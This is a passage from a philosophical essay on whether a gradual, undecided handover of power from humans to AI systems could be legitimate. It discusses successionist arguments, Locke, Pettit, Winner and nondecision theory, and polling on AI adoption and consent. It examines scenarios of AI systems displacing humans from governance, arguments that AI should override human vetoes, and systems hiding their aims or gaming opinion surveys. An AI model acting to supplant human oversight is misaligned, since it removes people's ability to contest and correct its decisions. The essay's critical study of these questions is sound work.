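The comparison also leaves out the human children. If AI systems are humanity's descendants, so are the claims handler's grandchildren, and in the sixtieth year one set of descendants has displaced the other. Hanson partly concedes this. He compares AI systems with people who leave Earth to settle in space, and says it would be a mistake for people on Earth to oppose these settlers as rivals before any exist. But he allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space, and almost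 every parent is in a similar position with AI.

Nina Panickssery, in *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, accepts very gradual change as long as each generation comes from the one before, approves of it, and does not find itself replaced at any moment. She compares this with humans evolving from chimpanzees. She contrasts it with chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat, only for the llamas to become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llama example concerns extinction, but it also raises a problem for peaceful disempowerment, because slow, non-violent change led by admirable creatures can still replace those who were there before.

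Bentham's Bulldog defends gradual succession only under certain conditions. Before humans hand over most decisions, they should have strong evidence that the AI systems are not secretly pursuing other aims. The systems should be better at moral philosophy than the best humans, have stable preferences, remain willing to change their values for good reasons, and have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. Ideally, an early handoff would also leave humans a legal way to take power back. Bentham's Bulldog worries about profit-maximising systems gaining control of most of the world's resources, which is roughly what happens in the sixty-year story, and also expects that even a gradual handoff would require some specific decisions, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system.

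The main argument is that AI systems could govern better, since they could be wiser and kinder than any human leader. They would also be less likely to ignore the suffering of animals or of conscious machines, which might one day vastly outnumber people. Giving humans a veto over such systems would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democracy matters only because it leads to good decisions, and notes that few people object to denying children the vote.

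Anyone who shares Simmons's view will reply that being good at governing doesn't give anyone a right to govern. The examples are also weaker than they look, because a chess player can choose and sack a coach, and children get the vote when they grow up, whereas humans might never catch up with AI systems. But the essay raises a serious problem for people who rely on democratic rights. If conscious AI systems one day outnumber humans, and everyone subject to the laws should have a say in them, then keeping humans in control would mean denying the vote to most of the population.

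### The eighteenth-century aristocracy

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, compares humanity with the aristocracy of the eighteenth century. Aristocrats could have tried to hold back the industrial revolution to stay powerful for a few more decades. But they were individuals with different interests, and many gained from the new industries, some by becoming industrialists themselves. Their class lost much of its influence, but its members did not necessarily live any worse, and most other people eventually lived better. Barnett thinks few people today regard this as bad. He argues that humans could likewise share control with AI systems without becoming poorer, and might even join them by copying their minds onto computers. If AI systems can have interests of their own, he sees no good reason to reserve the future for humans.

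When asked what humans would have to trade once machines did everything better, Barnett answered that they would still own land, companies and investments, and could live as pensioners do now. He added that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, but the law protects her. Hanson had made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He wrote that people choosing a country to retire to would care more about whether its inhabitants respected property than about whether the inhabitants shared their values. He argued that humans could have a long and comfortable retirement if robots used the same law to keep peace among themselves and with humans.

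Pensioners are safe partly because younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have neither reason to protect humans. They might still respect human property because breaking the law in one case could weaken it for everyone. But people have often kept strict property laws among themselves while taking land from outsiders, as European settlers did in America. Another reader asked Barnett whether humans would earn as much on their investments as AI systems would, since otherwise the AI systems would eventually own everything. In the sixty-year example, AI systems earn much more, and humans are left with 7% even though everyone obeys the law.

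In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that most change has been lawful and peaceful for at least a century. That century also included the Second World War and several revolutions in which whole classes lost their property. The aristocracy declined peacefully in some countries and violently in others, so Barnett's comparison gives only limited reassurance that a ruling group can lose power safely.

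His comparison also supports undecided succession less than it seems to, because people decided on much of what the aristocracy lost. On the night of 4 August 1789, French nobles in the National Assembly proposed giving up their own feudal privileges. In Britain, the Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the parliamentary seats that landowners controlled. In 1846 a Parliament full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept the price of their grain high. In 1911 the House of Lords voted by 131 to 114 to give up its veto over most legislation, though only after the government had threatened to create hundreds of new peers. Economic change had weakened the aristocracy before each of these votes, and the Lords voted under heavy pressure, but they knew what they were voting on and 114 of them voted against it.

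The aristocrats also lost power to people whom they had unjustly excluded. Whether humans would be losing power to a group they had unjustly excluded depends largely on whether AI systems are conscious or have interests that count morally. If neither is true, nobody would gain the freedom that ordinary people gained when the aristocracy declined. Even if one is true, humans could lose more than the aristocrats did. A duke who lost his privileges became one citizen among millions with roughly the same abilities, and he could still stand for Parliament and win. Humans who gave AI systems equal rights might keep their votes but have little chance of ever winning an election again.

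## The case that the missing decision is itself a failure of legitimacy

The British lords who gave up their veto in 1911 knew what they were voting on, and historians can name the day. If humans lost control of the world through gradual disempowerment, there might be no day on which anyone decided it. Some critics think the lack of a decision would by itself make the result illegitimate, however well AI systems governed. They can argue that nobody has authorised AI systems to rule, that people would lose the ability to contest decisions, or that whoever profits from the lack of a decision is exercising power without answering to anyone. These arguments are independent, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

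### Authorisation

The simplest argument starts from Locke's premise that rulers can get the right to rule only from the people they rule. People confer that right through acts such as ratifying a constitution or electing a parliament. Gradual disempowerment involves no such act. For example, one minister signs a contract for software that reads insurers' filings, and a later minister lets the software propose rules. Neither has authorised it to govern the insurance business, and probably neither had the power to.

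Authorisation is less demanding than the consent Simmons requires, because a majority or a group of representatives can give it. A parliament can ratify a treaty on its country's behalf even if some citizens oppose it. Critics therefore need only show that no body entitled to speak for people ever agreed to AI control, not that each user of AI failed to consent.

Even Thomas Hobbes, who wanted rulers to have almost unlimited power, thought that government began with an act of authorisation. In a passage of *Leviathan* (1651) quoted by Chung and Schiff, each person declares "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself". But Hobbes also treated continued obedience as a sign of acceptance, so a Hobbesian could say that AI systems already have enough authority if they keep the peace and people obey them. Chung and Schiff object that people in Hobbes's theory obey because their survival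 depends on it, so their consent cannot be told apart from submission.

A popular version of the argument is that nobody held a referendum before AI companies released their systems to billions of people. Steven Boykey Sidley makes this complaint in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, quoting the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that six people are determining the future of eight billion "without their consent". The academic paper *Progress without Consent* (Obucic, Nurovic and Poturak, 2026), which calls itself a "conceptual provocation", similarly argues that companies are automating society without a social mandate, and that innovation moves faster than democratic institutions can work out its effects. It proposes moving AI development out of isolated laboratories and into the public sphere, where citizens can debate it and give or refuse democratic consent.

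Harris describes people who decide for everyone without a mandate. In gradual disempowerment, even the heads of AI companies might only be doing what their competitors force them to do. The authorisation argument applies in both cases because it depends only on the absence of a mandate, whether or not anyone seized power.

### Printing, cars and the internet

An obvious objection is that nobody held a referendum on printing, cars or the internet either, and few people consider them illegitimate. Sidley partly anticipates this, granting that democracy was not designed for industrial monopolies or mass broadcasting and that it adapted to them "messily". He also admits that he has no idea what question would be on a ballot about AI.

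Although nobody voted on whether to have these technologies, lawmakers did decide how to regulate them. In 1695 the English Parliament let the licensing law for printers lapse, after Locke wrote a memorandum against it. A British law of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896. In 1996 the United States Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Printers, carmakers and website owners all became powerful, but legislatures could still make and later change the rules for them.

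Supersession would differ from earlier technologies because AI systems would take over making the rules. The comparison with those technologies therefore does not defeat the authorisation argument, but it does limit it to the question of who has the right to govern. The argument does not show that a company needed a referendum before releasing a chatbot. Sidley's more careful claim, that the public should have a say in governing systems that shape billions of lives, does not require one either.

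### Technologies that work like laws

Governing people is sometimes hard to separate from selling them something useful. Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that innovations are "similar to legislative acts or political foundings" because they establish a framework for public life that may last for generations.

Winner's example is a machine for harvesting tomatoes that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. California had about four thousand tomato growers in the early 1960s and about six hundred in 1973, although total output rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. According to Winner, nobody has claimed that this was a plot, and two scholars who studied the dispute cleared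 the developers of wanting to concentrate the industry. If a legislature had passed a law with the same effects, there would at least have been a debate and a vote.

Winner thinks that people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology. Once they have bought equipment, invested money and formed habits, that choice disappears for practical purposes. Societies make these choices "consciously or not", and Winner later compared the process to sleepwalking. If the ministry wants its officials to keep writing the rules for insurers, it can easily arrange this when it first buys the software. This would be much harder after the officials had retired and the insurers had rebuilt their systems around machine-written rules.

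If Winner is right, the history of technology offers less support to people who defend a succession that nobody decided on. Nobody voted to adopt the tomato harvester, but farmworkers still had a complaint, and a group representing them sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a handful of private interests. The university answered that this reasoning would require it to stop all research with any practical use. That is a fair warning against taking the comparison with legislation too literally, since people could hardly invent anything if every influential machine had to be passed like a law. Winner asks only that people consider technologies as carefully as they consider political rules, though he thinks the reasons for and against adopting some of them matter as much as those for and against an important new law.

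Winner also quotes a writer who claims that "if you accept nuclear power plants, you also accept" a scientific, industrial and military elite to run them. Someone could likewise say that accepting AI means accepting rule by AI. Winner responds to such claims by asking whether a technology requires a particular arrangement of power or merely suits it. An atom bomb requires a strict chain of command because it is so lethal. Solar panels suit local control, but a central authority could run them too.

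A ministry can use software to read filings without letting it write the rules, so accepting the software does not mean agreeing to be governed by it. Competition could still make it expensive to keep people in charge. Winner observes that in societies that depend on large technical systems, practical necessity tends to crowd out other moral reasons. People who appeal to liberty or equality are told "that's no way to run a railroad". An official who wanted people to keep writing the rules for insurers would probably be told something similar.

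### Contestability

Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, does not require citizens to have consented to their state. He considers whether a state might be legitimate because it benefits its citizens, because its officials are able and virtuous, or because it does not impose an independent will on its citizens. He prefers the last, following a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. Republicans often give the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave is still not free, because the master could become cruel and nobody could stop him. Citizens who depend on their rulers' goodwill are in a similar position. In Pettit's view, citizens avoid this dependence by sharing equally in control over what the state does.

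For Pettit, then, AI systems would not have a right to govern merely because they were wiser and kinder than human politicians, as Bentham's Bulldog hopes they will be. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* retells an Isaac Asimov story that shows what might be wrong with such an arrangement. Four supercomputers run the world economy and bring peace and prosperity. They also quietly ruin the plans of a few people working against them, who never learn why they failed or how to seek redress. Although nearly everyone is better off, people cannot object to decisions they don't know about.

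Pettit argues that in a legitimate state, citizens who disagree with a law should contest it within the system, and the state should give them ways to do so. They can vote, go to court, use the media or demonstrate. They can also break the law openly and accept the punishment, to show others that they think it should change. But this civil disobedience works by communicating with people who can change the law. If AI systems made the laws and humans could no longer alter them, a protester might persuade all her neighbours without changing the law.

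People could lose these abilities while keeping the formal procedures. Suppose a woman complains to the ministry because her insurer has refused to pay for a flooded kitchen. In the first year, an examiner reads the file and overrules the insurer. Five years later, the examiner sees a recommendation from the ministry's AI system and rarely departs from it. After fifteen years, nobody at the ministry knows the rules well enough to tell whether the system is wrong, although the complaint form is still on the website. Sorota describes such officials, who seldom override the machine, partly because they have forgotten how. Sorota also writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", so a better explanation of the refusal would not solve the problem.

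Sorota cites the Netherlands, where the government used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with little human involvement. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, and the scandal contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. The case shows how much harm automated decisions can do before anyone corrects them. But the Dutch could still hold their government responsible, which people might be unable to do once AI has superseded humanity.

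*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how people might lose the ability to contest decisions. Governments keep spending on visible crises and lose the experts who could plan ahead. They then delegate more to AI systems, which leaves even fewer people able to question the results. In the simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Combining formal ways to contest decisions with guaranteed attention to important but less visible problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but does not prevent it. The dates are illustrations more than forecasts, because no society has gone through such a process. But a right of appeal is plausibly worth little once nobody can argue the appeal. Sahoo wants humans to keep making some important decisions even if AI systems would be faster, because people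 who never practise deliberating lose the ability.

The comparison with printing, cars and the internet does little to weaken the contestability argument. People could still contest how others used these technologies, and printing made it much easier to criticise those in power.

### Nobody chose the present either

Garfinkel's point that nobody chose the modern world also applies to keeping things as they are, since a society that refused AI would still leave much undecided. This is a serious problem for the authorisation argument. Critics who rely on it must either find an act that authorised today's institutions or accept, as Simmons and Otsuka largely do, that existing states lack legitimacy too. Critics who accept this can still say that AI systems would have no right to rule, but not that this makes AI rule worse than what people have now.

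The contestability argument is stronger because it depends on whether people can challenge an arrangement, rather than on how it began. Nobody chose the present tax system as a whole, but voters can replace the politicians who maintain it. If people could not replace AI systems in a similar way, the two cases would differ in the respect that matters most to Pettit.

Pettit's treatment of the system of states complicates this answer. History has left people with that system and no agent could abolish it, so he does not ask whether it is justified. If a state gave up its power, others would likely take over its people and territory, so he thinks a state does not continue to exist by choice and does not dominate its citizens merely by existing. Someone could argue that AI control, once established, would likewise be something nobody had chosen and nobody could undo.

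But Pettit still thinks that each state must answer to its citizens for how it uses its power. By the same reasoning, AI systems might not dominate people simply by existing, but they would if they governed without human control. However, Pettit makes demands of states because people can make states change. If humans could no longer make AI systems do anything, there would be little practical point in telling them what they ought to do. The contestability argument is therefore most useful while people can still act on it.

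Pettit's theory also faces the same difficulty as Locke's idea of a trust if thousands of AI systems share control. Pettit treats the state as an agent with a will that it can impose on people. A republican could object to one AI system's power over its customers, but would find it harder to say who was dominating humanity as a whole.

### Five theories applied to AI in government

Chung and Schiff apply five social contract theories to governments that already use AI. The table lists what each theory requires and the main problem Chung and Schiff find.

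| Theorist | What makes power rightful | Problem with AI in government |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A sovereign enforces the law and keeps the peace | It may be unclear who is responsible for a decision |
| Locke | Rulers protect people's rights, and people can withdraw their consent | People cannot realistically avoid public services that use AI |
| Jean-Jacques Rousseau | Citizens make the laws they live under | Technical systems apply rules that citizens had no part in writing |
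| Rawls | Free and equal people could accept the rules under fair conditions | People cannot inspect systems that may be biased against them |
| Nozick | Nobody violates anyone's rights | People may have no practical alternative to an automated decision |

They conclude that AI in government falls short on all five theories, and that the causes are structural, lying in how people design, deploy and control the technology. Some of their examples suggest a less uniform result. They say a Hobbesian government could justify AI policing purely because it reduced crime, even if it targeted some communities unfairly and damaged trust. They also say a private company's AI could acquire enormous power over jobs and credit without violating property rights, and that Nozick's theory is poorly equipped to assess such power. Locke, Rousseau and Rawls would have clear grounds for complaint in such cases,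 but Hobbes and Nozick might have few.

The comparison is conceptual, so it does not measure how well any government performs. It considers AI systems as intermediaries between citizens and the state, not as rulers. Its findings are relevant to supersession mainly because the problems it identifies would grow if humans withdrew further.

Most of the remedies Chung and Schiff propose would keep decisions open to challenge. They want the law to name an accountable authority for every public AI system and officials to be able to reverse decisions that affect people's rights. Before a government used AI to decide who qualifies for welfare, claimants and caseworkers would review the rules along with the engineers. Chung and Schiff also suggest surveys that track whether people believe the systems are fair. The results would be useful, but Simmons's objection to Weber applies to them, since AI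 systems that influence public opinion could raise their own scores.

### Questions that never come up

The absence of a decision can also result from the use of power. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied who ran New Haven by looking at who started or blocked important policies. A citizens' commission never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose. They argued that people also exercise power when they uphold values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public debate.

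*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls this "nondecision-making". It occurs when prevailing values, accepted rules and existing power relations "effectively prevent certain grievances from developing into full-fledged issues". The paper borrows an example from a study of a small American town where school administrators had serious complaints. They kept quiet because they knew that the town had rural values, settled everything by unanimous vote and put few professionals in leadership positions, so the town's leaders never had to refuse them anything.

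A missing decision is different from a decision to do nothing. If a minister considers banning AI-written rules and rejects the idea, voters know whom to blame. Suppose instead that several officials want to raise the matter but stay silent because colleagues who questioned earlier software were not promoted. The minister never considers a ban, and the supplier keeps its contract without having to defend AI-written rules to anyone. The supplier may not know that it has this power. *Two Faces of Power* describes a form of domination in which "those who actually dominate are not conscious of it themselves", because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

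Critics of AI policy describe ways in which a question could be kept off the public agenda. Obucic and colleagues object to what they call the depoliticisation of AI. Winner notes that people who oppose a new machine often look "antiprogress", which discourages others from joining them. Sidley thinks the public debate has been distracted by smaller matters, such as when the stock market will crash or which language model is smartest. But he also reports that the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, told an AI summit in Delhi that the future of AI cannot be left to "the whims of a few billionaires". Since AI itself is on the agenda, a critic would have to show that a narrower question, such as whether humans should keep the final say, is being kept off it.

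The nondecision argument also covers fewer cases than it appears to. Bachrach and Baratz hold that one person has power over another only if their aims conflict and the other complies for fear of losing something. They imagine a sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has not exercised power over him. By this standard, nobody exercises power over the claims handler when she happily uses her AI assistant. If no one at the ministry doubted the AI-written rules, there would be no suppressed grievance, and critics would need a different argument.

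Benefiting from an outcome also doesn't show that someone had power over it. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom *power and luck* (2012) quotes, defines power as the ability to change outcomes "from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction a person wants. By this definition, a supplier that sells software to a ministry that would have automated anyway is lucky, but it has power if it persuades the ministry to drop a rule that officials must approve every change. *power and luck* criticises how Keith Dowding, who built on Barry's work, separates power from luck, but the distinction is still a useful check on the claim that AI companies must be in control because they are getting rich. A company that was only lucky at first could still use its profits later to keep awkward questions from coming up.

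The nondecision argument still holds when AI is compared with earlier technologies, but critics have to make the case for each technology separately. Winner gives a possible example in the American buses, buildings and pavements that for many years shut disabled people out of much of public life, mostly through neglect. In the 1970s disabled people organised and made this a public issue, and designers began to rebuild. Nobody had voted on the old designs, but that did not excuse them.

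The objection that the status quo was also never chosen is stronger here, because people can keep an issue off the agenda to prevent change as well as to allow it. Suppose a medical association quietly discourages hospitals from considering an AI system that would detect cancers earlier. Patients would be worse off without knowing there was anything to decide. The nondecision argument counts against the association as much as against the software supplier, so it does not favour human control as such.

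### Whether a vote would be enough

People who doubt the value of a formal decision can point out that voters are often ill-informed and that majorities sometimes do terrible things. Suppose a government holds a referendum on permanently handing its powers to AI systems, and 52% vote in favour after a campaign full of false claims. Few people would think this was clearly better than handing over those powers gradually without a vote.

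The authorisation argument can survive this objection, because a decision can be necessary without being sufficient. A jury may be prejudiced or confused, and a judge may have to set its verdict aside, but that does not entitle the police to imprison people without a trial. Similarly, a dishonest referendum might fail to authorise AI rule, but holding no referendum would not authorise it either. Critics must still say what makes a decision good enough, and the more they require, the fewer existing governments will meet the standard.

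The objection strengthens the nondecision argument, because a referendum can leave out the option most people want. Many voters might like AI systems to draft laws while humans keep the power to reject them. If the ballot offered only full AI government or a ban on AI in the public service, whoever wrote the question would have made the most important decision before anyone voted.

By Pettit's standard, even a fair referendum in which every adult understood the proposal and voted for it would not make permanent AI rule legitimate, because people born the next year would still live under a power they could not control. A society could also drift into heavy dependence on AI without ever voting on it and remain legitimate, provided its citizens could still overrule the systems and take the work back. The contestability argument therefore withstands the objection, but it does not really support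 the view that the missing decision makes supersession illegitimate, because it implies that the loss of control is illegitimate whether or not anyone voted for it.

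## What people's use of AI shows about their choices, knowledge and wishes

The argument that people are consenting to supersession depends partly on whether they take up AI freely, know roughly where it may lead, and would object if they minded. Polls and experiments offer some evidence on each point, but most participants live in the United States, so the results are weak evidence about humanity as a whole.

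### How many people use AI

Estimates of how many American adults use AI in 2026 range from about half to nearly four fifths, partly because pollsters ask about different things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and 49% said they used chatbots. The figure in 2024 was 33%, though the question's wording has since changed. In May, 73% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) said they used AI at least once a month. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 79% said they had used or interacted with AI in the past month.

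Interacting with AI may involve no more than glancing at the AI summary above a list of search results. Someone who does this has not taken up AI in the way the claims handler has. In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries, more than used chatbots, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. It is hard to see how people could consent to anything by doing something they are not sure they have done.

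The polling company Gallup found in February 2026 that half of 23,717 American employees used AI at work, up from 21% in 2023, and 13% used it daily, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* (2026). In November, Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users were spending less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. They seem to be getting roughly what the claims handler wanted.

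### Whether people could refuse

The best figure on how many people are required to use AI comes from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Among those with jobs, 44% used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone who said their job required AI also used it for work, about seven in ten people who use AI at work have a job that requires it.

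Many of these seven in ten may like using AI. Their jobs might "require" it because a manager has told them to use it or because the work would take too long without it. The usage figures don't show how many use it only because they fear losing their jobs, as the claims handler's colleague does.

Evidence about what people lose by refusing to use AI is mostly anecdotal. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old who works in the electrical department of a Home Depot in Florida. He asks an AI assistant on his own phone for help about once an hour, and thinks his job "would suffer" if he couldn't, because he would have to tell customers he didn't know. Joyce Hatzidakis, an art teacher in California, chose to use ChatGPT to improve the tone of her messages to parents, then switched to Google's Gemini when her school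 district adopted it. Neither describes consequences of refusing that are so severe they would obviously fail Simmons's conditions for consent.

People have less choice when a company adds AI to a product they already use. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes a young man who complains about AI answers in Google searches: "It's forced upon me. I have no option to not use it." Other respondents similarly complained about features they hadn't asked for. The young man could use another search engine, but someone whose employer or bank chooses the software may not be able to switch.

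Milder social pressure can also affect what people do. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz and Pape (2025) asked people to imagine relying on either an AI system or a human expert. On average, participants expected more regret after choosing the AI, but the difference was smaller when they read that using AI was the norm. Kornowicz and Pape conclude that people copy others partly to avoid regret. Simmons would probably treat this as ordinary awkwardness, which does not invalidate consent.

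Many people avoid AI, or at least the kinds they notice. About half of American adults do not use chatbots, and the share who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in early spring to 21% in the summer. A defender of the consent view could fairly cite them as evidence that people can refuse, but those who refuse are disproportionately old. In the February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, 2026). Some older people have never heard of chatbots, but retirement also makes AI easier to avoid, since retirees have no employer to satisfy or classmates to keep up with.

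### What people would pay for everyone to quit

People may freely use a product and still wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with TikTok and Instagram. In the summer of 2023, they recruited more than a thousand American college students and asked active users how much they would have to be paid to give up their accounts for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they were paid and whether they had to quit.

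Each student considered three situations. In the first, she would quit alone. In the second, she would decide whether to quit after the researchers had asked all the other participants at her university to do so for money. In the third, everyone taking part would quit, including her. The average answers were:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | wanted $55 | wanted $47 |
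| Quitting after others were asked to | wanted $39 | wanted $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

A simple model explains how the same person can want money to quit and also be willing to pay for everyone to quit. Let u(1, X) be the benefit a student gets from using TikTok when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) the benefit she gets from staying off it while they use it. If nobody uses TikTok, her benefit is zero. The payment she wants for quitting alone is the difference between using it and being left out:

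u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55.

Her willingness to pay $24 for everyone to quit means that u(1, X) = −24. It follows that

u(0, X) = −24 − 55 = −79.

For the average user, being the only person without TikTok is as bad as losing $79, while using it reduces the loss to $24. It therefore makes sense for her to use TikTok while everyone else does, even though she is right to wish it would disappear. These figures are approximate, because only students who took part would have quit.

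Users disagree more than the averages suggest. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found in *Product market traps in social media* that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to quit. When the researchers included students who did not use TikTok, the average payment for a collective break rose from $24 to $43. Among users who wanted the platforms gone, the reason they gave most often for staying was fear of missing out.

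One possible explanation is that the students just disliked technology companies or thought their friends spent too long on their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with map apps, and found that people wanted those to continue to exist. A more serious limitation is that only 57% of the people who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People willing to give up social media for a month may like it less than those who refuse.

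The experiment supports the criticism of revealed preference that the example of the two insurers illustrated. Most of the TikTok users in this sample would have paid to leave the platform, provided the others left too, yet anyone who looked only at downloads would conclude that students were pleased to live in a world with TikTok.

### Parents who pay for AI and would ban it

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) later applied a similar idea to AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents got the subscription if they named a price higher than a randomly drawn sum, and otherwise got that sum, so they could not gain by naming a false price. The two main experiments included 1,992 parents.

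Parents gave a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points, and by around $11, or more than 60%, from the lowest scenario to the highest, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a summary of the journal study. Further experiments suggested that parents did not take other families' use as a sign of quality. When they learned that more teenagers used AI, they did not rate it significantly higher or become less willing to ban it.

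The researchers also warned some of the parents. In the first experiment, with 993 Americans, everyone read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. About half also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they later had to work without it. The warning changed what parents believed about the long-run effects, but they offered almost exactly as much for the subscription as parents who had not read it. However, 57% of the parents who read the warning said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of those who had not.

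This result weakens the defender's appeal to public warnings. Parents in the experiment heard a warning, believed it, and kept buying the product, but more of them wanted to stop everyone from using it. Subscription counts would not have shown this change.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents who favoured a ban why they let their own child use AI. The most common explanation, though only about a fifth gave it, was that the child would otherwise fall behind. One family allowed it "so he can keep up with his peers". The researchers think open-ended answers understate how common this reason is. In another experiment, most parents said they would not allow their child to use AI if other children did not.

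The experiment is limited evidence about supersession. The warning concerned a teenager's mathematics, not control of the world, and 43% of the parents who read it still did not want a ban. People also sometimes respond to warnings. When the researchers repeated the study without mentioning the short-term benefits, the warning had a somewhat larger but still small effect on what parents would pay. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms and countries also adopt AI for fear of falling behind, which is plausible, but they tested this only on parents.

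### What users know

Heavy use of AI does not seem to teach people much about it. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether each of twelve statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, about what people would get by guessing if they had to choose yes or no. Daily users averaged 49%, but 82% of them said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. The test covered AI in general, so it doesn't show what people know about its long-term effects. The case for gradual release implies that experienced users are well informed, but these results suggest that this can't be assumed.

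People have heard that AI could be dangerous. In a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A year earlier, 67% of more than 4,400 adults told Ipsos that AI would have consequences beyond human control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. These answers count against the criticism that people have no idea of the risk, and a defender of the tacit consent argument could reasonably say that the warnings have reached most of the American public.

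But the danger people have in mind may not be gradual disempowerment. When a reporter asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, about AI, he mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots attack humanity. Someone who expects a robot uprising could use an AI assistant every day without thinking that this brings the uprising closer, and she might be right. Ordinary use is, however, part of how gradual disempowerment happens. "Consequences beyond our control" is also a broad phrase. The same poll asked about political chaos and job losses, so some respondents may have been thinking of those.

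The widespread worry that people will lose skills is closer to the gradual process. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* (2025) found that Americans were more concerned that AI would make people less able to do things on their own than that they would miss opportunities by not using it. The officials in the imaginary ministry suffer a similar loss when they forget how to write rules. But a person can expect others to lose skills without concluding that humans will lose power over their institutions.

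People have also had trouble predicting how fast AI would develop. In March 2026, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was moving faster than they had expected. Those who started using AI earlier may have expected much slower change. Even people who predicted the pace accurately would meet only part of the knowledge condition.

Many people seem to think the outcome does not depend on them. In a poll published in October by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Theusch told the reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". By Hume's standard, such fatalism counts against tacit consent, even when it is well informed.

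### What users want

In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. About eight in ten people in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

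Some people who worry about AI also use it, according to surveys that ask the same respondents about both. These surveys only partly support a defender who might suspect that the worried people and the users are different people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center classed respondents as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as light users if they had used it a few times at most.

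| View in June and July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| The government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are much more hopeful about AI than non-users, but they want regulation nearly as often. In the Rutgers research, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults. The contrast between use and opinion is even sharper among adults under 30, who use chatbots more than any other age group. Of these adults, 48% expect AI to harm society over the next twenty years, a higher share than in any older group, and only 14% expect it to do good.

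The questions most relevant to supersession are about who should make the final decision. Rutgers asked about hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and priority for medical procedures. For each, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% did not want AI involved at all. More people would accept it as an assistant. For example, 34% would let it help with hiring as long as it did not make the final decision. Many people apparently want AI to do some of the work while humans stay in charge, but adoption figures don't separate them from people who would be happy to hand over the decisions too.

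These results make it difficult to infer from people's use of AI that they approve of humanity being superseded, but people can consent to something they disapprove of. Polls can therefore refute only the claim that people would not use AI so much if they objected to where it was going.

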